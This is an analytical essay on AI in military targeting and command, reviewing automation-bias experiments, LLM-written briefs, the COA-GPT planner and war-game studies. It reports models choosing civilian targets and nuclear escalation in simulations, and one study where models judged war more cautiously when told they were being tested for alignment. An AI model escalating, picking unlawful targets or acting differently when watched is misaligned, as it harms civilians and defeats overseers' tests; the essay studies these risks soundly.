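The aircraft task involves no deaths, even hypothetical ones. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the decisions that Israeli officers described in Gaza. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the two scholars who warned about the loss of restraint in targeting, ran it with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and tested the replica in two experiments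 on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a University of Haifa project to find out whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or would prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who answers for its errors.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's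 *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

The Israeli experiment is the most relevant evidence on targeting so far, because it tested a realistic system on many members of an army that uses such systems. But it compares trust in AI with trust in people, and both can be too high. Suppose a careful review would approve 40 of 100 proposed strikes, but officers approve 70 when the proposals come from human analysts and 60 when they come from software. The officers trust the software less than their colleagues, yet they still approve 20 strikes too many on its advice. Comparing the two approval rates would show aversion to AI, while comparing each rate with the careful review would show over-reliance on both sources. The Israeli result is therefore good evidence against the idea that an AI label makes soldiers more credulous, but much weaker evidence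 that they check AI advice enough.

The added detail can close the gap in approval either because people approve more strikes that software proposes or because they approve fewer that analysts propose. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion, which suggests that people approved more of the software's proposals. That is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, which would be the more valuable effect. In the case of Lavender, an officer who saw that a man's rating depended on his phone could have asked whether the man had given the phone to his brother. An explanation would have helped less with the civil defence workers whom the developers had reportedly labelled as militants, because it would have correctly described how the system applied a wrong label.

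These findings can be right even if the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, and added nothing but a stamp of approval, described his work accurately. An experiment shows what soldiers are inclined to do when they can choose, but an army can order them to do otherwise. The army had reportedly authorised reliance on Lavender, and the officer's superiors were pressing for more targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests in a footnote that the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. As the West Point paper notes, if an organisation's procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a bias in the user.

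### Pilots choosing between a soldier and a drone

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (2024), the French researchers Marchand, Maille and colleagues made pilots choose between a human adviser and an AI one. The pilots imagined that they were on a close air support mission, attacking ground targets near friendly troops. Half of the 74 participants were student pilots, with an average age of 24. The others were pilots or navigators from fighter squadrons who had flown such missions, with an average age of 38. All of the participants were men.

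In each trial, the participant saw two aerial images of different places. One came from a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Both images matched the target's description. Each had a reliability figure of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% beside it. The participant had five seconds to click on one image. Each participant completed 64 trials, four for each combination of reliability figures.

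| Share of choices for the human adviser | Students | Experienced aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both labelled equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly followed the more reliable adviser, and the experienced aircrew did so more consistently. When the two advisers were labelled equally reliable, both groups leaned towards the human controller. The experienced group chose the controller 71% of the time, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students did so 60% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). The result contradicted the researchers' prediction that older and more experienced people would favour the AI.

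The reliability labels make this a cleaner test of algorithm aversion than the West Point study, because they give a standard for judging each choice. If the labels are true, preferring the controller is a mistake when the AI has the better label, but does no harm when the labels are equal. Experienced aircrew chose the controller in 28% of the trials where the AI had the better label, and chose the AI in only 11% of the trials where the controller had the better label. For students, the figures were 37% and 24%.

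An example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that exactly one of two conflicting images is right, that the AI is 90% reliable and the controller 50%, and that their errors are independent. The AI will then be right in nine of ten disagreements. A pilot who always follows it picks the right target 90% of the time. One who chooses the controller in 28% of cases is right in

0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 68%

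of them. The 28% is an average over all the trials in which the AI had the better label. People chose the controller less often when the difference between the labels was large, so the real loss in this case would be smaller.

The preference may stem more from familiarity than from the use of AI. The experienced aircrew knew the controller's job from real missions, while the drone was imaginary. They may also have reasoned that a controller on the ground can see where friendly troops are, which a reliability figure does not cover. The study cannot separate the effects of age and experience because the two groups differed in both.

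### What senior officers say they would trust

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, described a survey he ran on which AI systems officers would trust. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine scenarios about a war with a country almost as strong as the United States. Lushenko varied nine attributes of the AI, such as its precision, its purpose and who oversaw it. The officers rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

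The senior officers trusted systems more if these were precise, gathered intelligence instead of attacking, and worked under human supervision. They also considered civilian casualties, the protection of their own troops, the contribution to the mission and compliance with international law. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. In November, Lushenko asked nearly 500 students in university officer-training programmes the same questions. The students were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a great deal to the mission.

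The survey helps show which features matter to the people who will become generals and admirals. Lushenko points out that the officers do not represent the whole military. The survey's more than 800 ratings are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ratings would be, because they come from only about 100 people and each person's ratings tend to be similar.

A bigger limitation is that stated trust in a system is different from reliance on it. An officer may set a high standard on a questionnaire and a lower one with 50 detections to review in a morning. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, yet its use continued to spread. People reviewed Maven's detections, so this does not contradict the officer who asked for 95% from unsupervised systems. It does suggest that armies adopt software for reasons that a question about trust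 will not reveal, such as a shortage of analysts.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from their definitions. They use similar terms for different comparisons.

| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | First answer with answer after advice | Automation bias highest among people who knew a little about AI |
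| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approval of strikes with AI or human intelligence | Preference for human intelligence, until more detail removed it |
| Marchand and colleagues | 74 French aircrew and students | Choice between an AI and a human adviser | Reliability mattered most, with some preference for the human |
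| Lushenko, Modern War Institute | Nearly 100 senior officers | Stated trust in systems with different features | More trust in precise, supervised and non-lethal systems |

The French team reports no automation bias, in the sense that pilots did not prefer the AI to a person. The West Point paper uses the term for cadets giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and found that this sometimes happened. Both findings could easily be true of the same pilot, who might trust a human controller more than a drone but still trust the drone more than his own judgement.

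When people see the advice also matters. In the aircraft task, people answer before they see any advice, and many will then want to defend their answer. Maven draws its yellow box before the analyst has looked at the image, and Lavender's rating came before the officer's review. Both would probably produce more agreement with the AI than the aircraft task, because the person has no earlier answer to defend. None of the five studies tests this by showing one group the advice before they answer and another group the advice afterwards.

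Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about AI in some experiments but not others, perhaps because the kind of risk differs. The Israeli participants' distrust grew with the expected collateral damage, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that the danger of firing near friendly troops may explain why they found no preference for AI. But they also cite a 2012 experiment with 40 people from an air base, 40% of them military, who chose the automated aid more often as the risk rose. In a strike on a house, the harm comes from approving, so an officer with doubts can refuse, whereas a Patriot crew that doubted the symbol for an incoming missile might have died by waiting. None of the five studies puts people in a situation where ignoring the machine could kill them.

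Time pressure encourages people to rely on software when the alternative is to check or work something out themselves, as it was for officers who would otherwise have had to read a file on every name. The French pilots had five seconds and still tended to follow the human controller rather than the drone. Time pressure gave them no reason to prefer the drone, since they could follow the controller just as quickly.

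The accuracy of the advice may be the most important difference between the experiments and real systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People stop checking an aid that is nearly always right. This effect is hard to reproduce in an experiment because a highly accurate AI produces too few errors to study. If the AI in the West Point study had been wrong 2% of the time, the cadets' 516 rounds would have included about ten pieces of wrong advice. At the rate the cadets followed wrong advice, they would have made only one error. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time, which produced enough errors to count but made the AI less accurate than any system an army would buy.

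### Whether training and explanations change reliance

The studies give some evidence that training helps, though none randomly assigned people to a course. Cadets did better than civilians, and experienced French aircrew followed the reliability labels more closely than students did, but the groups in both comparisons differed in many other ways. The 2022 survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could move people from slight distrust to the level of knowledge at which automation bias is highest. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

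Older research is less encouraging. Marchand and colleagues cite aviation experiments from around 2000 in which neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the automated aid's recommendations eliminated automation bias. The aids of that period were much simpler, and they doubt that results from early automation carry over to AI. Still, telling people to be careful is the easiest form of training to provide, and these experiments are a reason to expect little from it.

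The evidence for explanations is more direct, since the Israeli researchers changed what the display showed and saw people's decisions change. That evidence mainly concerns people trusting AI too little, but *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research suggesting that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research favours designs that get users to question the output and check it independently.

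To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to give people the same explanations for right and wrong recommendations and count the approvals of each. For example, an explanation that raises approval of good targets from 60% to 80% and of bad ones from 20% to 40% reduces aversion but doubles the number of bad strikes approved. An explanation that raises approval of good targets to 80% and cuts approval of bad ones to 10% improves judgement. Researchers who measured only the overall approval rate might count both explanations as successes.

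### Withheld information, teams and weeks of use

All five studies gave people either advice or a description of a system and asked for a response. None tested what happens when a filter removes information. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Yet omissions were the main danger in the bridge example, and the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data were relying on it for a warning, not following wrong advice.

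Suppose researchers hide 20 vehicles in a set of images. People working alone find 15. A second group, using software that marks 16 of the vehicles, finds those 16 but only one of the four the software missed, for a total of 17. The software improves the score, but people working alone would have found about three of those four. If the enemy learns which vehicles the software tends to miss, he will use more of them, and the group with software will do worse than the group without.

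The participants also decided alone. In a headquarters, an analyst knows that a lawyer and a commander will review the target after her, and they know she has already checked it. The extra reviews could catch errors, or knowing about them could lead everyone to check less. Marchand and colleagues review earlier research that found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second person does not necessarily prevent it. A sensible experiment would give wrong advice to a whole chain of reviewers, tell some of them that others had already approved it, and see who objected.

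None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the effects of tiredness or habit. West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and the French pilots' 64 decisions took at most five minutes and 20 seconds. Officers who review dozens of targets a day for weeks will see the system succeed and fail, provided someone tells them the results, and their trust could rise or fall. In one study that the French team cites, people at first preferred an automated adviser but shifted towards the human one as they dealt with both. Repeated use of a system that is nearly always right might equally teach people to stop checking its advice.

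Long use could also change how responsible people feel. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the technology when something goes wrong. It also mentions "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. These are predictions that would take months or years to test. Simpler skills might also fade without practice. The West Point cadets could check the algorithm's answer against the wings and tail because they had practised doing so a few minutes earlier. An officer who has relied on a system for a year may not have made an identification without it in that time.

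## Language models that summarise reports and propose plans

In most of those experiments, people had to accept or reject a label or a single recommendation. A large language model instead writes prose that can summarise a night's reports on one page, as models inside Maven reportedly do, or propose a set of plans for achieving a commander's aim. An officer who reads that prose may never open the reports behind it.

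Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjust it to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. To summarise a log of reports, software puts them into the model's input with an instruction such as "summarise for the commander in 200 words". The model then writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time. If the log is too long for the input, another program selects which reports to include, so the filtering starts before the model writes anything.

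This process keeps no separate record of where a statement came from or how probable it is. Such details reach the commander only if the model writes them out, and under a word limit they compete with everything else for space. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems may undermine careful judgement through framing effects, in which people judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. For example, a plan described as having "an 80% chance of success" may look better than the same plan described as one that "fails one time in five".

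### Three reports and one sentence

In an invented example, a brigade's log on Monday morning contains three reports about a river crossing where the bridge is down. On Thursday, a prisoner being questioned for the first time said that the enemy's 4th Brigade would attack there "this weekend". On Sunday, a drone filmed about 30 vehicles in the woods nearby. One analyst thought they were probably assault vehicles, and another thought they belonged to a repair unit. That evening, an enemy engineer complained over the radio that his bridging equipment had not arrived.

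The model writes, "4th Brigade is massing at the north crossing and will attack this weekend."

| What was lost | What the reports contained | What the sentence does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Only an untested prisoner named the brigade and its plan | States both as facts |
| Date | He spoke on Thursday, about a weekend that is now over | Makes "this weekend" mean the next one |
| Probability | The vehicles were "probably" for an assault | Says the brigade "is massing" |
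| Dissent | A second analyst saw a repair unit | Leaves it out |
| Contrary evidence | The bridging equipment had not arrived | Leaves it out |

An officer who checked the sentence for invented facts would find almost none, because nearly everything in it comes from a report. The missing date probably does the most harm, because it makes the prisoner's prediction, which had already failed, look like a new warning.

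The sentence also sounds more probable than it is. It makes three claims, which are that the vehicles belong to the 4th Brigade, that they are there for an assault and that the assault will come at this crossing. If each claim is 70% likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

British intelligence analysts have standard ways of recording some of what this summary lost. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes a "Probability Yardstick" (a fixed set of phrases for how likely something is) and separate ratings for how strong the evidence is. An analyst might call an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one prisoner's account. A summary that kept "likely" but dropped the confidence rating would still mislead.

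Readers of intelligence that AI helped to produce also need to know how far to trust the AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned research on this from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The researchers spent seven months studying how to communicate AI-assisted intelligence to senior government decision-makers (Tsolova, 2024). According to the foreword to CETaS (2024), questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as much as to traditional sources.

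A commander should treat a model that writes briefs as a source and know its record. Grading a model is in some ways harder than grading an informant, because the model's accuracy may change with the length of the log it summarises, the wording of the instruction or a software update that nobody at headquarters noticed.

### Measuring overstatement and omission

Evidence that language models overstate what they summarise comes from science writing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites work by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), which documented that models summarising research overuse generics, or general claims that leave out their limits. An example is "the drug relieves pain" when the trial found relief in 60% of patients. A military equivalent would be "the enemy moves fuel at night", based on two of the three convoys that scouts saw last week. The 2026 study suggests that models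 may overuse generics because they treat sweeping claims as more credible than their readers would. In that study, models gave scientific conclusions, including generics, higher ratings than either laypeople or scientists did.

It is uncertain how well this applies to military reports. The study suggests that, to reduce misinformation, developers may have tuned models to treat scientific sources as reliable. That tuning would not make a model treat a prisoner's statements as reliable, but a preference for short, general sentences could affect any kind of summary.

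Omission is harder to measure because someone has to know what the summary should have contained. Suppose officers review 200 old logs and mark the item in each that the commander most needed. In 180 logs, several reports mention the item, and in the other 20 it appears only in one analyst's dissent. If a model keeps all of the 180 and half of the 20, its supplier could truthfully advertise that it retains 95% of the most needed items, even though it omits half of those found only in a dissent.

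### How COA-GPT builds a plan

Language models can also write courses of action. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a system they built at the US Army's research laboratory on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Standing instructions tell the model that it is a commander's assistant, give it excerpts from doctrine on ways to attack and defend, and limit it to two kinds of order. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.

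The commander then supplies the mission, which in the tests was to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. A written description covers the terrain, including four bridges and their coordinates, and a data file lists the type and position of every unit on both sides. The model returns a named plan with a short summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. Software draws the plan on a map, the commander types any changes she wants, and the model rewrites it. The model produces a first plan in seconds, and the final plan is ready in a few minutes.

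Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. Even without human feedback, the text-only version on average beat earlier AI methods, including one that had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. After two rounds of feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, perhaps because each unit had to follow its opening order to the end, while the expert could react throughout.

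The 3.4% gap is less precise than it looks. Each version of COA-GPT fought 50 battles by playing five plans ten times each. The game mostly turns out the same way if the orders are the same, so the effective sample is closer to five than to 50. In every test, the human feedback consisted of the same two instructions, which told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft and to split most of the ground force against its artillery. Much of the improvement may have come from these tactics, which a person supplied.

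The scoring reflects a judgement about how much losses matter. A plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed, so trading units one for one did not change the score. A general who rejects that trade would have to change the scoring before she could trust the ranking.

The tests also left out most of the difficulty of the Monday brief. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, and nearly all of them moved to fixed defensive positions and stayed there. The data format had no way to mark a unit as doubtful, and the model had no order for scouting the crossing before deciding what to do. Goecks and Waytowich say they want future simulations to include an enemy with its own intentions and strategy.

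### Plans that depend on the brief

Suppose that the commander in the river example accepts the Monday brief and asks for a plan to defend the north crossing. A simulation gives the best plan an 80% chance of success if the 4th Brigade attacks there. If the brief is wrong and most of her force is in the wrong place, the chance is 30%. Since the brief has a 34% chance of being right, the plan's real chance of success is

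0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.3 = 47%

The screen would show 80%, because whoever set up the simulation entered the brief as fact.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper to COA-GPT, proposes a planning suite that would give success probabilities and uncertainty estimates for each plan. These estimates would help if they covered doubts about the reports as well as chance in combat. A planning program that received only a summary could not account for doubts the summary left out.

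McDowell and colleagues illustrate their idea with an imagined major whose unit comes under rocket attack. The system offers three plans, ranked by expected success. The first two have much better figures, so the major analyses only those. The paper presents this as good use of the system, and during an attack it may be. It also fits what Talbert calls the triage trap, except that the major could see that a third plan existed.

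The same paper gives a good reason to be careful about speed. Staffs repeat things, discuss them in groups and restate them in different words, and McDowell and colleagues think these habits help to create enough shared understanding and trust for a large force to work together. They warn that new technology often replaces these habits. If officers receive a plan in seconds instead of arguing for a day about which bridge to use, they know only what is written in the plan and may not know why it avoids the southern bridge.

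### War games from 2024 and 2025

Researchers have tested what models advise or choose in a crisis mainly through simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the decision-makers of invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common overall. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced all the models from 2024, so the studies of them are now mainly of historical interest.

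*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested whether language models pick lawful targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were tested in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions to check for regional bias. All three chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average casualty value of the strikes the models chose, a score for expected harm to civilians, rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. An army's choice among these models for its planning software would therefore affect how often its staff had to notice and reject an unlawful strike.

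### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, made three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played one side 14 times, so Payne's percentages convert to these counts:

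| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

In both cases where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a severe action short of that, and a random accident escalated it. Payne had added these accidents, which could make an action more extreme than the one the model chose. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

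Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a staff that tested such a model in open-ended exercises could badly misjudge what it would propose under a deadline.

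The setup of the games probably caused some of the aggression. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios gave a rising power an opportunity that might not come again. The games also had winners, and a model playing to win under those instructions may behave differently from one advising a president.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which courses of action eight models recommended in 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

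The difference from Payne's results is partly a matter of length. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, the chance of at least one such choice in a game of 16 turns, about Payne's average, would be

1 − 0.98^16 = 28%

This is far below Payne's figures of 64% to 86%, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as an opponent who also escalates.

### Answers that change

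Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once gets one confidently worded answer with a short rationale, and no sign that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different doctrines and some threaten early nuclear use. But an analyst who used such a model to predict an enemy's next move might mistake a pattern in the model's training data for insight into that enemy.

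Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer about starting a war, even if the sentence contains no information about the war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied five factors between low and high, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, in all 32 combinations. Half of the 12,800 prompts began, "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models.

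Adding the sentence also changed what the scores depended on. Without it, the chance of success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims were the largest factor for 12, mostly because success and public support counted for less. There was no clear sign that civilian deaths counted for more.

If an army's acceptance test makes clear that it is a test, the model may look more cautious than it will be in a headquarters, where nobody tells it that it is being tested. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but the practical problem is the same whether or not they were.

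### Advice that no commander received

No human commander in these studies received a model's advice and then made a decision. Payne put each model in command of a country, and Chupilkin asked models to imagine being in command. Jensen and colleagues collected models' recommendations but did not show them to anyone. Their study also had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the figure for a group of generals would be higher or lower than 23%.

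The results therefore show what a model might propose to a commander, but not how she would respond. She might reject a nuclear threat at once, especially as soldiers in some experiments were wary of AI advice. Or seeing a nuclear threat among the options might make a large conventional attack look moderate. To find out, researchers would have to give some staffs a model's plans and others only human ones, then compare their decisions. They would also need to test the model with an army's own instructions, documents and tools, because Jensen and colleagues point out that these may change how it behaves.

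Research on persuasion suggests that fluent text could influence judgement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in written conversations about policy. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), or about 12.9 points.

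This evidence applies indirectly to a headquarters, because the AI's task was to persuade, whereas a brief is supposed to inform, and because a commander knows more about her own battle than most people know about a policy issue. But planning software may lead a model to advocate for its plans without anyone intending it. In COA-GPT, the model must explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, but the template has no field for reasons why the plan might fail, so an officer reading the plans is given only arguments in their favour.

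### Raising options that a staff missed

The same fluency could help a staff that has settled on an answer too early. A captain worried about his career may hesitate to tell a general that her favourite plan is bad, but a model can write the case against it in a minute. It can also draft ten plans where a tired staff would stop at three. A division planning the next day's attack often has time to use a model this way, though the crew of the Vincennes would not have.

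Jensen and colleagues offer modest evidence that models will go beyond the options they are given. In a small follow-up, they added "none of the above" to the lists and invited models to propose something else, which the models did in 40 of 136 answers. In the arms-control scenarios, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Most of the 40 proposals were variations on a listed option rather than new ideas, but short lists tend to leave out options such as conditional cooperation.

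Inconsistency in a model's answers can be useful. If a staff asks a model the same question five times and gets three different plans, the staff learns that the choice is less clear than any one plan made it seem.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that helps a staff to recognise novelty and deception. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible, since officers who consult the same model may all raise the same objection.

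The model's answer also depends on which documents it is given. If the commander gives it the full log and asks what contradicts the Monday brief, it may well find the missing bridging equipment and the analyst who saw a repair unit. With only the brief, it can still write a fluent objection, but it can't include either of these because the brief doesn't mention them.

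## Safeguards in data, software, staffing and training

An officer who has only the Monday brief can't notice the missing bridging equipment either, however sceptical she is. A safeguard has to act at the step where the fault arises, and most failures involve several steps. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike described an accumulation of smaller decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Any of several checks might have prevented the school's destruction, and each would have required time or staff.

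### Target records and their age

Recording provenance takes users little effort if software does the logging. An officer who opened the entry "six fuel trucks" could then see that it came from a drone image from 05:40 and an intercept from the previous evening. The program could also detect when two reports rest on one intercept and count them once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, in their 2026 brief for CSET, expect decision-support systems to reduce retyping errors and make it easier to track which version of the data is current.

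The display must show when somebody last looked at the place, which may be long before somebody last edited the record. If it shows only the edit date, and moving the record to a new database resets that date, a ten-year-old classification will look new.

If a site's record has an expiry date, officers may not strike the site after that date until an analyst has examined recent images of it. The Minab school had its own entrance by 2016, so a three-year limit would have required at least three reviews between then and February 2026.

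The Pentagon already had a weaker version of this rule in the warnings that commanders reportedly overrode before the Minab strike. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source said. A commander can ignore such an alert without consequence. If only a named senior officer could lift the block, and had to write down a reason, that officer would have to take responsibility for using the old record.

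Analysts had reportedly updated their records of mobile and higher-threat sites first. That makes sense for missile launchers, which can move, but it leaves fixed buildings, where civilians may have moved in, until last. The time allowed between updates could depend on the risk to civilians as well as the threat, with perhaps one year for a building in a town and five for a radar on a bare hilltop.

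Reviewing site records is manageable if an army spreads the work over several years. Suppose a command keeps records of 10,000 fixed sites and each review takes two hours. Reviewing every site once in three years would take about 6,700 hours a year, or four full-time analysts. Reviewing every site annually would take 12. The greater danger is that bored analysts will renew records without checking the sites, so the system should at least require them to attach a new image.

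The 2019 analyst's note was in another system, so the two systems had to be connected for anyone to notice it. An expiry date would not have brought it to anyone's attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied a similar problem with data on America's own ammunition, aircraft and crews, and found that the obstacles were mainly bureaucratic. Units keep the data in their own spreadsheets, and the owners worry that others will misread it or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every part of the department to maintain catalogues of its data, which suggests the work has gone slowly.

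Connecting databases also spreads mistakes further, because a wrong label in a shared database reaches every headquarters at once, as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. Linked systems should therefore keep conflicting entries side by side and suspend the target until somebody resolves the conflict. If the newer or more official entry had overwritten the other, the analyst's note might have disappeared.

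Since the strike, Central Command has added open-source data on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to 72news.ru, relaying Bloomberg. Some defence officials and experts still warn privately that a repeat is quite likely.

### Auditing what the filter removed

A filter can show users what it removed. A line on the screen might read "9,500 set aside: 6,000 duplicates, 3,000 routine, 500 unclear", and an officer could open any of the groups. This needs only storage and a little screen space, and it lets users recover removed items, as in Talbert's hotel exercise. But the line doesn't indicate whether any of those items are important, and a busy officer will seldom open them.

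An audit has people read a sample of the discarded reports. Suppose a filter passes on 500 of a day's 10,000 reports and discards 9,500, of which 20 mattered. If staff read 1,320 of the discarded reports at random, each of the 20 has a chance of 1 − 1,320/9,500, or 0.861, of being outside the sample. The chance that the sample misses all of them is

0.861^20 = 0.05

So staff must read about 1,320 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 that mattered. At a minute each, that takes 22 hours. On average, they would find about three.

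Reading a sample of discarded reports is a reasonable way to measure the filter, though a poor way to recover lost reports, and it can be spread over several days. If the filter fails at a steady rate, reading 132 discarded reports a day for ten days gives a 94% chance of finding at least one important report and takes a little over two hours a day. The estimate will be rough. Finding three important reports in 1,320 would suggest that the filter drops about 22 a day, but the true figure could easily be five or 60.

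Staff could read fewer reports by sampling only the rejects that scored just below the threshold. If 15 of the 20 were among the 2,000 highest-scoring rejects, staff would need to read only about 360 for the same 95% chance. But this sample would miss cases like the people half hidden by leaves in the bridge example, who scored far below the threshold in nearly every frame. Part of the sample therefore has to be random, even though that part is the most tedious to read.

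Auditors also need to be able to recognise important reports. "Six trucks halted at bridge" may look trivial until an attack the next day. An army could audit some of the reports again after the battle, when it knows what happened. It could also hide the filter's scores from the auditors so that low scores don't bias their judgement.

### Uncertainty and alternatives on the screen

The confidence percentage on a label can be high even when the label is wrong, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that there are generally no tools yet to detect such failures automatically. A track record would be a more useful way to show uncertainty, for example "right in 140 of the last 200 cases with this score at dusk". Somebody has to check those 200 cases, and repeat the work when developers change the software or the enemy changes its camouflage.

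Colour codes leave out even more information. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist who works on leadership, notes in a Modern War Institute article that Gospel's target lists come with colour codes for expected collateral damage. If green meant fewer than 15 expected civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill one civilian and a strike expected to kill 14 would both be green.

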